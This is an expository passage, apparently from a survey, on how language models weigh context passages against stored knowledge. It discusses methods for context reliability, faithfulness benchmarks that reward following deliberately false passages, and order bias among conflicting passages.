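No fixed rule gives the right choice in all these cases. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) found that methods that always follow the context perform very poorly when it is wrong, while one that relies on stored knowledge gains nothing from correct context. Methods that left the choice to the model followed wrong context almost as often as those that always follow it. The paper proposes a method with an adjustable parameter for how reliable the context is likely to be. This method helps when the model knows something about the subject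 and the context is unreliable. On one benchmark, total performance hardly changed when the parameter was between 0.1 and 0.5, so a developer need not know the exact reliability. When the model knows nothing about the subject, a high setting works best, which amounts to following the context.

Faithfulness scores often presuppose this decision. *CUB* counts following a contradictory passage as correct because the passage may be more recent than the training data. That is sensible for news, but some of its contradictory passages are deliberately false, such as one that changes Barack Obama's birthplace. A model that rejects such a passage and gives the true answer scores lower. Liu and Chu, by contrast, count it as harm when a false statement lowers accuracy. In their experiments, the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B fell from 79.2% to 55.3% when a false statement such as "Tokyo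 is part of France" came before a question about Tokyo's country.

Passages can also contradict each other, so an instruction to follow the context doesn't settle which passage to use. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on such conflicts in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* and found a consistent bias toward whichever evidence came earlier. If the order of the passages carries no information about which is right, this bias is also a failure of invariance, because an irrelevant property of the prompt influences which relevant passage the model uses.
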